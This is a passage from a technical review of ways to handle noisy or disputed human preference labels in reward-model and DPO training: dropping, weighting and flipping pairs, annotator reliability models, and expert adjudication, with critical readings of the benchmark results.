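| OpenLLaMA 3B, RLHF | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2-7B, RLHF | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral-7B, RLHF | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

Filtering beat both the full data and random removal every time. It beat random removal by 6 to 11 points, though this compares the best result from each series. Mistral's random subset also beat the full data by more than 4 points, so differences of that size could be due to chance.

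The reward models' "calibrated accuracy", which is the average probability they gave to the response the annotator chose, rose, but they didn't become more accurate. If that probability rises while accuracy stays about the same, the model has become more confident, as the calculation for full consensus predicts. More confident rewards may well train the language model better, but they are a poor guide to how many people would agree.

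The last rule uses Yeh and Li's committee of six public reward models. The majority version drops a pair if at least four of them score the rejected response higher than the chosen one, and the unanimous version drops it only if all six do.

### Removal and flipping in PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li compared these rules in PrefCleanBench, which covers 13 cleaning methods and four datasets. Eight methods combine one of four ways of finding suspect labels (GPT-4o as a judge, the lowest reward gaps, a committee's majority vote and a committee's unanimous vote) with either removing the pair or flipping its label. Of the other five, which use heuristics, two keep the 6,000 prompts with the most complex or diverse topics, and three measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response.

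The datasets differ a lot in size and origin. Crowdworkers labeled the 160,800 training pairs of Anthropic-HH. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback (54,825 pairs), and people and AI together labeled PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996 pairs), a dataset about harmful requests. HelpSteer2 has 8,677 training pairs, with labels from HelpSteer2-Preference, so its "uncleaned" version had already been filtered by the agreement threshold. HelpSteer2's total of 9,125 pairs matches the count Wang and colleagues had before they removed pairs with an average of zero, so about a fifth of the pairs may be near-ties.

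For each version of each dataset, Yeh and Li first trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses and then trained it further with DPO. When a pair is flipped, the model therefore learns first to imitate the response that annotators had rejected and then to prefer it. On 200 test prompts, GPT-4o compared the resulting model's answers with those of the model trained on unchanged data, with the answers presented in both orders. A reward model that wasn't used in the cleaning also scored the answers. The table shows this reward model's average rewards for the methods based on judges and reward models.

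| Policy | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Majority committee, removal | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority committee, flipping | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Unanimous committee, removal | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Unanimous committee, flipping | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
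| GPT-4o, removal | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o, flipping | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Lowest reward gaps, removal | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Lowest reward gaps, flipping | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |

Removal by the majority committee had a higher reward than every other method, including the heuristics, on all four datasets. GPT-4o rated the resulting model's answers as better than or equal to the baseline's on 65% to 77% of prompts. These percentages include ties, so a model no better than the baseline would score above 50%. With 200 prompts, they are accurate to within about six points.

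Removing suspect pairs generally worked better than flipping their labels. Five methods of finding suspect pairs (the four in the table and one heuristic) have both a removal and a flipping version, giving 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removal had the higher reward in 16 of them. It beat no cleaning in 13, while flipping did so in only 3. This fits the fact that flipping does harm unless most of the flagged pairs are actually mislabeled.

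Two of the four exceptions are on UltraFeedback, and the other two are under the unanimous rule, where flipping beat removal by 6.842 to 6.278 on Anthropic-HH and by a smaller margin on HelpSteer2. Six reward models are presumably right more often when they all agree, which would favor flipping. That doesn't explain PKU-SafeRLHF, where unanimous removal cut the reward from 6.318 to 3.273. The majority rule drops all the pairs that the unanimous rule drops and also drops others, yet it raised the reward to 8.478. Yeh and Li don't explain this. Two other reward models also scored the model trained after unanimous removal well below the baseline, so the fall isn't specific to one scorer. It may mean that training on this dataset is unstable, but the tables have no error bars that would help to judge.

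Majority removal also helped on every dataset under the two other scorers, except on UltraFeedback, where one scorer rated it slightly below no cleaning. But all these scorers may have preferences in common with the committee, and one is from the same developer as a committee member. A curator who removes pairs whose labels conflict with reward models' scores should expect some gain on a test scored by a reward model.

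Yeh and Li repeated the test with seven other training algorithms in place of DPO, and majority removal raised the reward in 26 of 28 cases. In one of the two exceptions, on HelpSteer2, the reward fell from 6.920 to 4.305. Results for other base models depended more on the dataset. With DPO, majority removal helped all five base models on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, three on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2, one of those by just 0.004. Removal may help less on a dataset that people have already cleaned.

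### How much to drop

The number of pairs that a committee or judge flags depends on its judgments, but a curator using a reward gap has to choose what percentage to flag. Yeh and Li tried four percentages.

| Share removed by reward gap | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| 10% | 6.143 | 3.992 | 5.998 | 5.657 |
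| 20% | 5.931 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| 30% | 6.333 | 3.842 | 5.884 | 6.401 |
| 40% | 6.057 | 3.731 | 5.870 | 6.544 |

They conclude that the best share is between 20% and 30%. The average rewards give weak support for this, since only 6 of the 16 filtered versions beat the full dataset, and the reward on UltraFeedback fell with every further cut. GPT-4o's comparisons look more favorable, but they count ties as successes.

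For the methods that need a percentage, the main comparison reports results for only one of the four percentages, which Yeh and Li describe as the best. They don't seem to have used a single standard to choose it. For reward-gap removal, the reported UltraFeedback result has the highest GPT-4o score but not the highest reward, and the reverse is true for PKU-SafeRLHF. A curator who has to pick a percentage in advance should expect somewhat worse results than these.

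A smaller dataset also means fewer training steps, which can change the result whether or not the dropped labels were wrong. One heuristic kept only the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, less than 4% of Anthropic-HH, regardless of whether their labels were correct, and the reward still rose from 6.001 to 6.720. PrefCleanBench has no random subsets of matching size, so its results can't separate the benefit of removing bad labels from the effect of training on less data. Lin and colleagues' random controls are better evidence on this point, although they cover only one dataset and a different rule.

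### What remains in the dataset

To see why removal did better, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority committee had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any details about the products. The responses were often generic or made up. Flipping the label on such a pair can't help, because neither response is worth imitating. Some of the other flagged pairs had correct labels, which flipping would have made wrong.

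They offer a similar explanation for why the committee beat GPT-4o, but it doesn't follow from their rule. They say that when both responses are harmful, GPT-4o has to pick one and so keeps about half of these pairs, whereas the committee's votes are mixed, so it is more likely to drop the pair. But if six models vote at random, the chance that at least four vote against the label is 22/64, or 34%, so the committee would drop fewer of these pairs than a single judge would. The committee's advantage must come from something else, perhaps just more accurate votes.

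Dropping also removes pairs that people had good reasons to dispute. Zhang and colleagues traced many disputes in HelpSteer2 to length and format, and some disputes in MultiPref were about safety. The reward model will still have to score long answers and borderline refusals when it is used to train a language model, but it will have trained on fewer examples of how people judge them. Keeping the pairs may not be enough to solve this, since ordinary reward models still scored one response clearly higher in disputed pairs even after training on every vote.

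Hard pairs seem to matter too. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, performance tended to fall once they dropped more than about half the data. They think the remaining pairs were so clear-cut that the reward model learned an overly simple version of human preferences.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports a comparable result for pairs without human labels. For each prompt, a language model wrote a checklist of requirements and then scored two responses on every item. The response with the higher weighted score became the chosen one. The researchers compared two ways of dropping near-ties, by the overall difference in score and by the largest difference on any single item. When they dropped 20% or 40% of the pairs, the choice of filter made almost no difference. When they dropped 90%, performance fell sharply on both of their benchmarks, and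 they concluded that some harder pairs are worth keeping. They did not test a random subset for comparison, so part of the decline could be due to having only a tenth of the data.

### Weighting pairs instead of dropping them

Dropping gives each pair a weight of either 0 or 1 in the training loss. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, allow any weight from zero upward and learn the weights from a small set of trusted pairs:

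$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; L_{\text{trusted}}\big(\theta(w)\big), \qquad \theta(w) \approx \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on pair $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, $\theta(w)$ is the reward model trained with those weights, and $L_{\text{trusted}}$ is that model's loss on the trusted pairs. The procedure starts with equal weights and trains the reward model for some steps. It then differentiates through those steps to calculate how a small change in each weight would have affected $L_{\text{trusted}}$. It lowers the weights of pairs that increased this loss, raises the weights of pairs that reduced it, and repeats the cycle.

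The main test used about 155,000 votes from users of Arena, a website where people compare AI responses. The trusted set contained 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, with labels from qualified annotators or automatic checks. Weighting reduced the loss on separate test pairs from the same source to 0.578, 15% lower than with equal weights. The best method that kept or dropped whole pairs reached 0.619. A model that always gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of 0.693, so the model trained with equal weights was barely better than guessing. When the dropping methods kept only a small share of the data, the preferred response in the remaining pairs was increasingly the longer one, and a reward model can learn to use length as a shortcut.

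The trusted set doesn't have to be large. Driss and colleagues tried using a fixed number of science pairs for ordinary training, for learning the weights, or for both. At every number they tried, test loss was lowest when they used 250 pairs for the weights and the rest for training.

The method takes much more compute than a committee vote because it trains the reward model several times. To reduce the compute needed, Driss and colleagues learned a simple formula that predicts a pair's weight from a numerical summary of its text. They fitted the formula with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and the weights still helped when they trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on new pairs. They tested only reward models, so it isn't clear how much a language model trained with those rewards would gain.

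With weighting, a curator doesn't need to decide whether a disputed pair is good or bad, only how much it helps. But how disputes are resolved then depends on the trusted set. If experts labeled it, votes that reflect other people's tastes will tend to lose weight, even when those people were perfectly consistent.

### Dropping annotators

A curator can also remove everything an unreliable annotator contributed, as HelpSteer2's vendor did with people who consistently disagreed with the rest. But low agreement doesn't distinguish a careless annotator from one with unusual tastes. Someone who always prefers short answers will look unreliable in a group that likes long ones.

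Checking whether annotators agree with themselves avoids this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often each of the 100 annotators of PluriHarms gave clearly different harm ratings to similar prompts. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Removing annotators at random would also change some verdicts, because a few people can decide a close majority.

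The changes weren't all random, though. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings averaging 13.19 points higher than the other half's, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Filtering by consistency would therefore make the dataset stricter about harm. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half of the 13-point gap, although the paper's abstract describes the full gap as the shift that filtering causes.

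Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases harm ratings toward permissiveness, but the scale's upper limit of 100 could explain at least part of it. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't be very inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has room to move in both directions. A filter based on differences in rating would then favor people who use the top of the scale, whether or not their judgments are better.

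A cutoff for inconsistency would also be hard to set. The median annotator gave conflicting ratings on 37% of similar prompts in PluriHarms and 56% in PRISM, so a strict cutoff would remove a large part of the workforce. Developers could not screen out inconsistent annotators during recruitment either, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency. The only way to find these annotators is to have people rate the same or similar items more than once.

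All of this evidence covers harm ratings, not preference pairs, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency produces a better reward model. A useful test would compare filtering with removing the same number of annotators at random, for the same reason that random subsets matter in tests of dropping pairs.

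## Settling disputes by vote or human adjudication

A curator who wants to keep a disputed pair and train on it in the usual way must decide which response won. The cheapest method is to count the votes already in the dataset. The curator can also give some annotators' votes more weight or pay for another human judgment.

### Majority vote

Majority vote gives each pair the label with the most votes. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) also describes a stricter version, which requires more than half of the votes. With two votes for A, one for B and one for a tie, A wins under the first rule but not the second. If no label wins, the curator can discard the pair or ask another annotator to break the deadlock. Majority vote often does about as well as more complex methods.

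How far to trust the result depends on the margin. Suppose one response really is better, and each annotator independently picks it with probability $p$. If A leads by $m$ votes, and neither response was more likely to be better beforehand, the odds that A is better are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^m$$

If each annotator is right with probability $p = 0.8$, a 5–0 vote is right 99.9% of the time, but a 3–2 vote is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single annotator, because four of the five votes cancel out. A tiebreaker on a 1–1 split also produces a label that is only as accurate as one person. Once the dataset records "A chosen", the ordinary loss treats the 3–2 label and the 5–0 label alike.

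### Weighting votes by reliability

If some annotators are more accurate than others, their votes should count for more. The usual method is the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It needs no gold labels:

1. Estimate the label of every item, starting with a majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their votes with the estimated labels.
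3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal judge the same ten pairs. All three agree on five. Ben is the only dissenter on two pairs, Cal on another two, and Ada on one. Majority vote would overrule Ada on that last pair. In the first round, Ada matches the majority 90% of the time and the other two 80%, so the odds that she is right on the last pair are

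$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 0.56$$

which is a probability of 36%. The majority still wins, but repeating the steps changes the result.

| Round | Ada's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Cal's | Chance that Ada is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 49% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 52% |
| Final | 0.95 | 0.72 | 72% |

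Ada outweighs the other two because Ben and Cal each disagree with her on three pairs but with each other on four. If their errors are independent, the best explanation is that she is usually right, though ten pairs are far too few for a real estimate.

The full algorithm doesn't assume that an annotator is equally accurate on every kind of item. It gives each annotator $j$ a confusion matrix, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that they answer $k$ when the true label is $t$. If $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s vote on item $i$ and $\pi_t$ is the overall share of items with true label $t$, then the probability that item $i$ has true label $t$ is

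$$\gamma_{it} \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

The algorithm then updates each entry of the matrix to the share of the annotator's votes that were $k$, weighting each item by $\gamma_{it}$. It also updates $\pi_t$ to the average of $\gamma_{it}$ over all items.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this to MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with "A", "B" and "tie" as the possible labels. They dropped pairs that came out as ties and gave less weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. They compared two language models trained this way with the same models trained on unweighted votes. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 11.7 points.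 For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, it rose from 35.6% to 38.3%.

Some of this gain may come from dropping more pairs rather than from better labels, because the algorithm raised the share of MultiPref pairs labeled as ties, and therefore dropped, from 12% to 29%. Dropping the pairs that annotators felt least confident about gave a win rate of 36.1%, so a simple filter produces only a little of the gain. A closer test would drop exactly the pairs that the algorithm labels as ties and keep the majority labels on the rest.

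The reliability scores are also hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues average each annotator's accuracy over the three possible true labels, so someone who never votes for a tie can't score above 0.67, however good their other judgments are. The mean score on MultiPref was 0.646, and most of the very low scores belonged to people who had labeled only a few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of votes as one annotator. Each of these "annotators" could be many different people, so the gains on that dataset can hardly come from knowing which people are reliable.

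### A consistent minority looks unreliable

Dawid-Skene assumes that every item has one true label and that annotators make independent errors in reporting it. Huang and colleagues say their estimated preference isn't meant to force a single correct answer, but the algorithm still counts every label that differs from that estimate as an error.

Suppose five annotators judge 100 pairs and all agree on 40 of them. In the other 60, the responses differ mainly in length, and three annotators always prefer the longer one while two always prefer the shorter one. The algorithm starts from the majority labels, so it scores the first three annotators as 100% accurate and the other two as 40% accurate, and later rounds change nothing. Because 40% is worse than chance, a vote for the shorter response from either of the two now counts as slight evidence for the longer one. All five annotators are consistent,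 and the scores would be reversed if the vendor had happened to recruit three people who prefer short responses.

This also happens with real annotators. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of scoring annotators on two datasets with known spammers, a set of harmful-language ratings and a survey of crowdworkers' opinions. One of the methods was MACE, a relative of Dawid-Skene that estimates how often each person gives the true answer rather than spamming. Filtering by these scores often removed people who disagreed rather than spammers. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best, and beyond that every method moved the average label away from the genuine annotators' average.

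The methods did badly partly because they were better at detecting random answers than repeated ones. Most real spammers were statistically indistinguishable from other annotators, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Someone who always clicks the most common answer will agree with the majority fairly often, unlike a careful dissenter.

### RE-PO

Dawid-Skene needs several votes on at least some items, and many preference datasets have only one per pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, a method presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, use the model in training as the second opinion. They assume that each pair has a "noise-free" preference and that annotator $k$ reports it correctly with probability $\eta_k$. If the model currently gives probability $p_i$ to the recorded preference, the probability that the label is correct is

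$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k + (1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}$$

For each batch of pairs, the procedure calculates $w_i$ and then updates the model with the loss

$$-\big[w_i \log p_i + (1-w_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

while holding $w_i$ fixed. It then moves each annotator's $\eta_k$ part of the way toward the average $w_i$ of their labels in the batch. The next batch uses the updated model and reliabilities.

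Suppose an annotator's reliability is 0.9 and the model gives their label a probability of 0.05. Then $w_i$ is 0.32, so the label is probably wrong. Ordinary DPO would push toward the recorded preference with a strength proportional to $1 - p_i = 0.95$. RE-PO's push is proportional to $w_i - p_i = 0.27$, less than a third as strong. Cao and colleagues say that a very low $w_i$ reverses the direction of training, but with DPO this can happen only if $\eta_k$ is below 0.5. Above that, $w_i$ is always higher than $p_i$, so training still moves toward a suspect label, but less strongly.

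RE-PO assigned one of its lowest confidence scores, a 3.7% chance of being correct, to a label for a prompt that asks for a document's category as a number and nothing else. Both responses start with the right number, but the chosen one continues with a long list of invented problems and answers, several of them wrong. A person reading the prompt would probably reject the label too.

The main experiments added RE-PO to DPO and three related training methods, each with two base models. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. In two of them, assuming the same small chance of error for every label did better than RE-PO. The largest gain, for Mistral-7B with DPO, came from an initial reliability of 0.9, while three other initial values gave gains of only 2.4 to 2.9 points.

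These experiments provide little evidence about disagreement between people, because the datasets had no annotator identities and the researchers treated all the labels as one annotator's. In a separate test on MultiPref, they used a separate reliability value for each of the 227 annotators. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%, with similar gains under a second judge model.

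RE-PO essentially measures an annotator's reliability by how well their labels fit what the model has learned so far. Annotators who systematically disagree with the model lose influence, whether they are careless or have different tastes. Cao and colleagues showed that the method can track known reliabilities, but they created the unreliable annotators by adding noise to labels and treated GPT-4o's judgments as the truth. They also acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method trust the wrong labels.

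### Asking people again

Reweighting votes is unlikely to help when most annotators get a hard question wrong. A person who looks at the item again may notice what the others missed.

| Method | What the adjudicator sees | Main cost | Record of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further annotator | The pair alone, if the new vote is to be independent | One more judgment per disputed pair | All the votes, if the curator stores them |
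| Expert ruling | The pair, and sometimes the earlier votes and reasons | Scarce expert time | The ruling, with a reason if the expert writes one |
| Discussion | A colleague's answer and arguments | Two people's time, and waiting for a partner | Labels before and after, and a transcript |
| Guideline revision | A group of disputes that one rule might settle | Writing the rule and relabeling the affected pairs | The rule, and the old labels if the curator keeps them |

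Medical imaging has clear protocols for expert rulings. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, two optometrists graded photographs of patients' eyes for diabetic damage without seeing each other's grades, the patient's history or the AI's result. A senior eye specialist ruled only on the cases where the optometrists disagreed, and the ruling became the reference answer. This uses little of the specialist's time, but if both optometrists make the same mistake, the specialist never sees it.

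There is good evidence that discussion can improve accuracy on questions with right answers. In *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), crowdworkers who had given different answers debated in pairs by live chat. In one task, they decided whether a sentence supported a claim, such as that someone had lived in a certain place. Discussion raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for an earlier system that showed each worker one prewritten counterargument. On a word-association task, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

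These workers had first passed training and a test, because untrained workers in early trials often argued without understanding the task. Chen and colleagues also noticed that arguments were more persuasive when they referred to the guidelines, so they rewrote one task's instructions as five short rules that workers could cite. Workers debating whether a cheerful tone is better than a neutral one would have no such rules, and the more persuasive person might simply win.

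A rise in agreement after a review is weaker evidence than a rise in accuracy. In *DeliChess* (2026), 12 trainee annotators labeled 34 messages from group discussions of chess puzzles and then revised their labels with guidance from a reference set. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. The increase shows that they learned to apply the reference, but agreement would have risen just as much if some of the reference labels had been wrong.

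Sometimes the best response to a dispute is to change the label categories, since ruling on each item would not fix them. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes annotators who began with separate labels for anti-autistic speech and for ableist speech in general. They often disagreed about the boundary between the two, and so did the dataset's creators. After discussing their disagreements, the annotators proposed a simpler set of labels.

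### Sending only some items to people

Experts can't review everything, so a curator needs a way to choose. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement among six language models. The models labeled 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions by following an early draft of a codebook, the document that defines each label. The researchers measured disagreement on each utterance with

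$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of models that chose label $c$ and $n$ is the number of models. $D$ is 0 when all six agree and 1 when each picks a different label. On a preference pair with only two possible labels, an even split gives 0.39, so a curator should rank pairs by this score rather than borrow a cutoff from a task with many labels.

Experts then labeled a selection of high-disagreement utterances and explained their reasons, and a language model used the labels and explanations to rewrite the codebook. Language models applying the new codebook to utterances that experts had already labeled by consensus matched the experts 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a codebook that two experts had revised in weekly meetings over six months. The new approach took only a few hours of additional expert time. When experts instead answered general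 questions about the disputes, without seeing the utterances, the best result was 60.5%.

The experts' input seems to have mattered, since instructions rewritten without it by two automatic methods did worse than the original draft. But the test measured how well language models follow each codebook, and a codebook written by a language model may be easier for other language models to use. The result doesn't show that human annotators would do better with it.

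Sending only disputed items to experts also leaves shared mistakes uncorrected. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* describes sending specialists about 1,000 eye images for each of two conditions because a human grader and an algorithm disagreed about whether the image was clear enough to grade. Where the two agreed on the severity of the disease and nobody had adjudicated the image, the researchers accepted the shared grade as correct. Any error the grader and the algorithm shared therefore became part of the reference standard. Sending experts a random sample of the agreed items would show how common such errors are.

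### Who counts as an expert

"Expert" can mean someone who knows the subject or someone who has practiced applying the guidelines. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* tested three retina specialists in Poland who knew the subject but had no special training in grading. All three agreed on 385 of 670 eyes, mostly healthy ones. Of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild disease, the specialists all agreed on severity for only two. The study recommends training specialists before they grade images.

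The "experts" in Yan and colleagues' comparison were highly educated employees with several rounds of annotation training, and the other group were members of the public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of responses, and their answers matched on 70%. They chose opposite winners on only 4.5%, so most of their disagreements were about whether either response was better.

The researchers then had GPT-4 judge 85 examples, picked mainly because the two groups disagreed on them. GPT-4 agreed with the trained group 64% of the time and with the public group 44% of the time. This doesn't show that the trained group was right, because GPT-4 and that group might just have valued the same style of answer. The paper's main text compares the 64% with the 70% as if AI annotators were less consistent with experts than people are, but the two figures come from different samples, and the 85 examples were deliberately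 hard.

A developer may also choose annotators because they agree with it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback. OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cutoff when selecting annotators, and acknowledged that it was aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. An adjudicator chosen this way knows what the developer wants, which helps in applying company policy, but their rulings aren't independent evidence of what is true or what the public prefers.

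### Facts, policies and values

An adjudicator can settle some disputes by checking the facts, such as whether a response gives the correct dose of a medicine or whether a piece of code runs. Skywork's human verifiers searched the web and ran code to make such checks. A second adjudicator with the same evidence should reach the same result, so the curator can test the quality of the rulings by having two people independently decide some of the same disputes.

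Checking cannot show whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends recording disagreements that come from annotators' beliefs and experiences, though it also says that tasks vary in how subjective they are.

Coyne argues that who should decide depends on the kind of question. For medical doses, the developer should defer to people with relevant knowledge. The developer can decide questions of tone, because it is the developer's product. Whether a song lyric is offensive depends on what a community thinks, so the developer should ask a representative group and keep the share who say yes, rather than look for one correct label. Who won a disputed election is a fact, but whether a chatbot should discuss it is a political choice, which Coyne argues a representative group should make.

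With a clear written policy, an adjudicator can check whether a response follows a rule instead of choosing between annotators' values. Annotators who disagree about physically disciplining a pet may still agree that a response breaks a rule against recommending it. But people who object to the rule will keep losing disputes that appear to be only about compliance.

Many pairs mix these questions. For example, one response may have the correct dose while the other has the better tone. Coyne recommends collecting judgments on each quality separately. An adjudicator could then correct the judgment about the dose and keep the split over tone. With a single overall label, the adjudicator has to weigh tone against dose, and the dataset will record only which response won.

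## Correcting labels with models

Human review of disputed labels is too slow and expensive for a dataset with millions of pairs, so curators often use a model instead. When the model's label differs from the annotator's, the curator can flip the label instead of dropping the pair. This turns a misleading example into a useful one if the model is right, but adds an error if the annotator was right.

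### How a model flips a label

The curator flags a pair when a judge, a reward model, or most or all of a committee scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one, and then swaps the two labels. A judge such as GPT-4o sees the responses in random order, because judges can favor a response for its position. Training uses the new label as if an annotator had given it.

Flipping a label discards information about the model's confidence. Reward gaps of −0.1 and −5 produce the same flipped label, although the first pair is nearly a tie. Flipping a fixed share of the dataset can be worse, because it may flip pairs with small positive gaps, where the model's scores already match the annotator's label.

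The category-number pair that Cao and colleagues found is a good candidate for flipping, since few people would dispute the new label.

### When flipping beats dropping

Suppose a model flags 100 pairs. Of these, 40 have wrong labels, 30 have right ones, and 30 have no correct order because the responses are equally good or people's tastes differ.

| Policy | Right labels | Wrong labels | Arbitrary labels | Right minus wrong |
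|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 30 | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Drop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip | 40 | 30 | 30 | +10 |

Flipping has the best total, but it leaves 30 newly wrong labels and 30 arbitrary ones in the dataset. In general, let $q$ be the flag precision and $u$ the share of flagged pairs with no correct order. The remaining share, $1-q-u$, had right labels. Flipping beats dropping on this count when

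$$q > 1 - q - u, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{1-u}{2}$$

If every pair has a correct order, flag precision must exceed 50%. In the example it only has to exceed 35%.

On this count dropping is never the best policy, because whenever flipping loses to dropping, keeping the original labels wins by the same amount. The case for dropping depends on costs that the count leaves out. Suppose a wrong label does $\lambda$ times as much harm as a right label does good, and an arbitrary label does $\mu$ times as much harm. Flipping then beats dropping only when

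$$q > \lambda(1-q-u) + \mu u$$

With $\lambda = 1.5$ and $\mu = 0$, the example's 30 mistaken flips now count as 45 and outweigh the 40 correct ones. Keeping the original labels is even worse than flipping them, so dropping the items is the best option.

A curator who cares about the error rate needs higher flag precision. Flipping gives a lower error rate than dropping only if the flipped labels are more accurate than the unflagged labels. Suppose the dataset also has 900 unflagged pairs, 90% of them correctly labeled. Dropping the flagged pairs leaves an error rate of 10%. Flipping them raises it to 12.4%, even without counting the arbitrary labels.

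Flipping a wrong label also adds little over dropping the pair if the model in training would have learned the right order anyway. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the strength of a label's push on the model is one minus the probability the model gives that label. Suppose the model has learned from other pairs to score the rejected response 2 points above the chosen one. The wrong label pushes against this with a strength of 0.88. Dropping the pair removes that push, and flipping the label also adds a push of only 0.12 in the right direction, so dropping gives most of the benefit. Flipping helps more when the rest of the dataset doesn't teach the right order, or teaches the wrong one.

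### How often the flags are right

Even a perfect reward model can't tell for certain that a single label is wrong. The Bradley-Terry model itself predicts that some people will choose the response with the lower reward. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated the resulting limit. If a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed, and the true reward gap is $d$, the lowest possible error rate in telling which it is from one vote is

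$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

This is 27% for a gap of 1, 12% for a gap of 2 and 2% for a gap of 4. Finding every reversed label in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires gaps of about $\log n$, which is 9.2 for 10,000 pairs. A contrary score is therefore least informative about the label for near-ties, which are the pairs people dispute most.

Luo and colleagues also reversed between 10% and 30% of nearly 20,000 UltraFeedback labels at random and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using its own reward gaps to flag suspect labels. This flagged about 30% of the reversed labels and 11% to 13% of the others. Between 24% and 50% of the flagged labels had been reversed. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because UltraFeedback has mistakes of its own and the test counted flags on those as false. Given this precision, the method gives suspicious pairs less weight instead of reversing them.

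In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) add a third option to keeping or flipping a label, which is to treat the pair as a tie. Their method compares each pair's reward gap with a running average during training. A gap well above the average counts as evidence that the label is correct, one well below it as evidence for flipping the label, and one near it as evidence of a tie. The loss mixes all three options in proportion to this evidence, and the tie part pulls the two responses' rewards together.

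On four test sets, the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model beat one trained with ordinary DPO 59.0% of the time. The win rate fell to 51.6% without the flipping part and to 57.6% without the tie part. The flips look valuable, but Cho and colleagues picked the test sets that showed the clearest differences. On two others, the full method did worse than ordinary DPO.

An improvement in the trained model also doesn't prove that the flips were correct. When Luo and colleagues ran PLC-DPO on their data with known reversals, the resulting model beat one trained with DPO on unreversed labels about 54% of the time. But when 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels were reversed, 10%, 20% and 30% of PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed pairs, the same shares that random corrections would achieve. Some of the gain may come from softening the training signal throughout the data. Cho and colleagues did find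 some ability to identify bad labels in their own test, where a corrupted pair got a higher flip weight than an uncorrupted one about 73% of the time.

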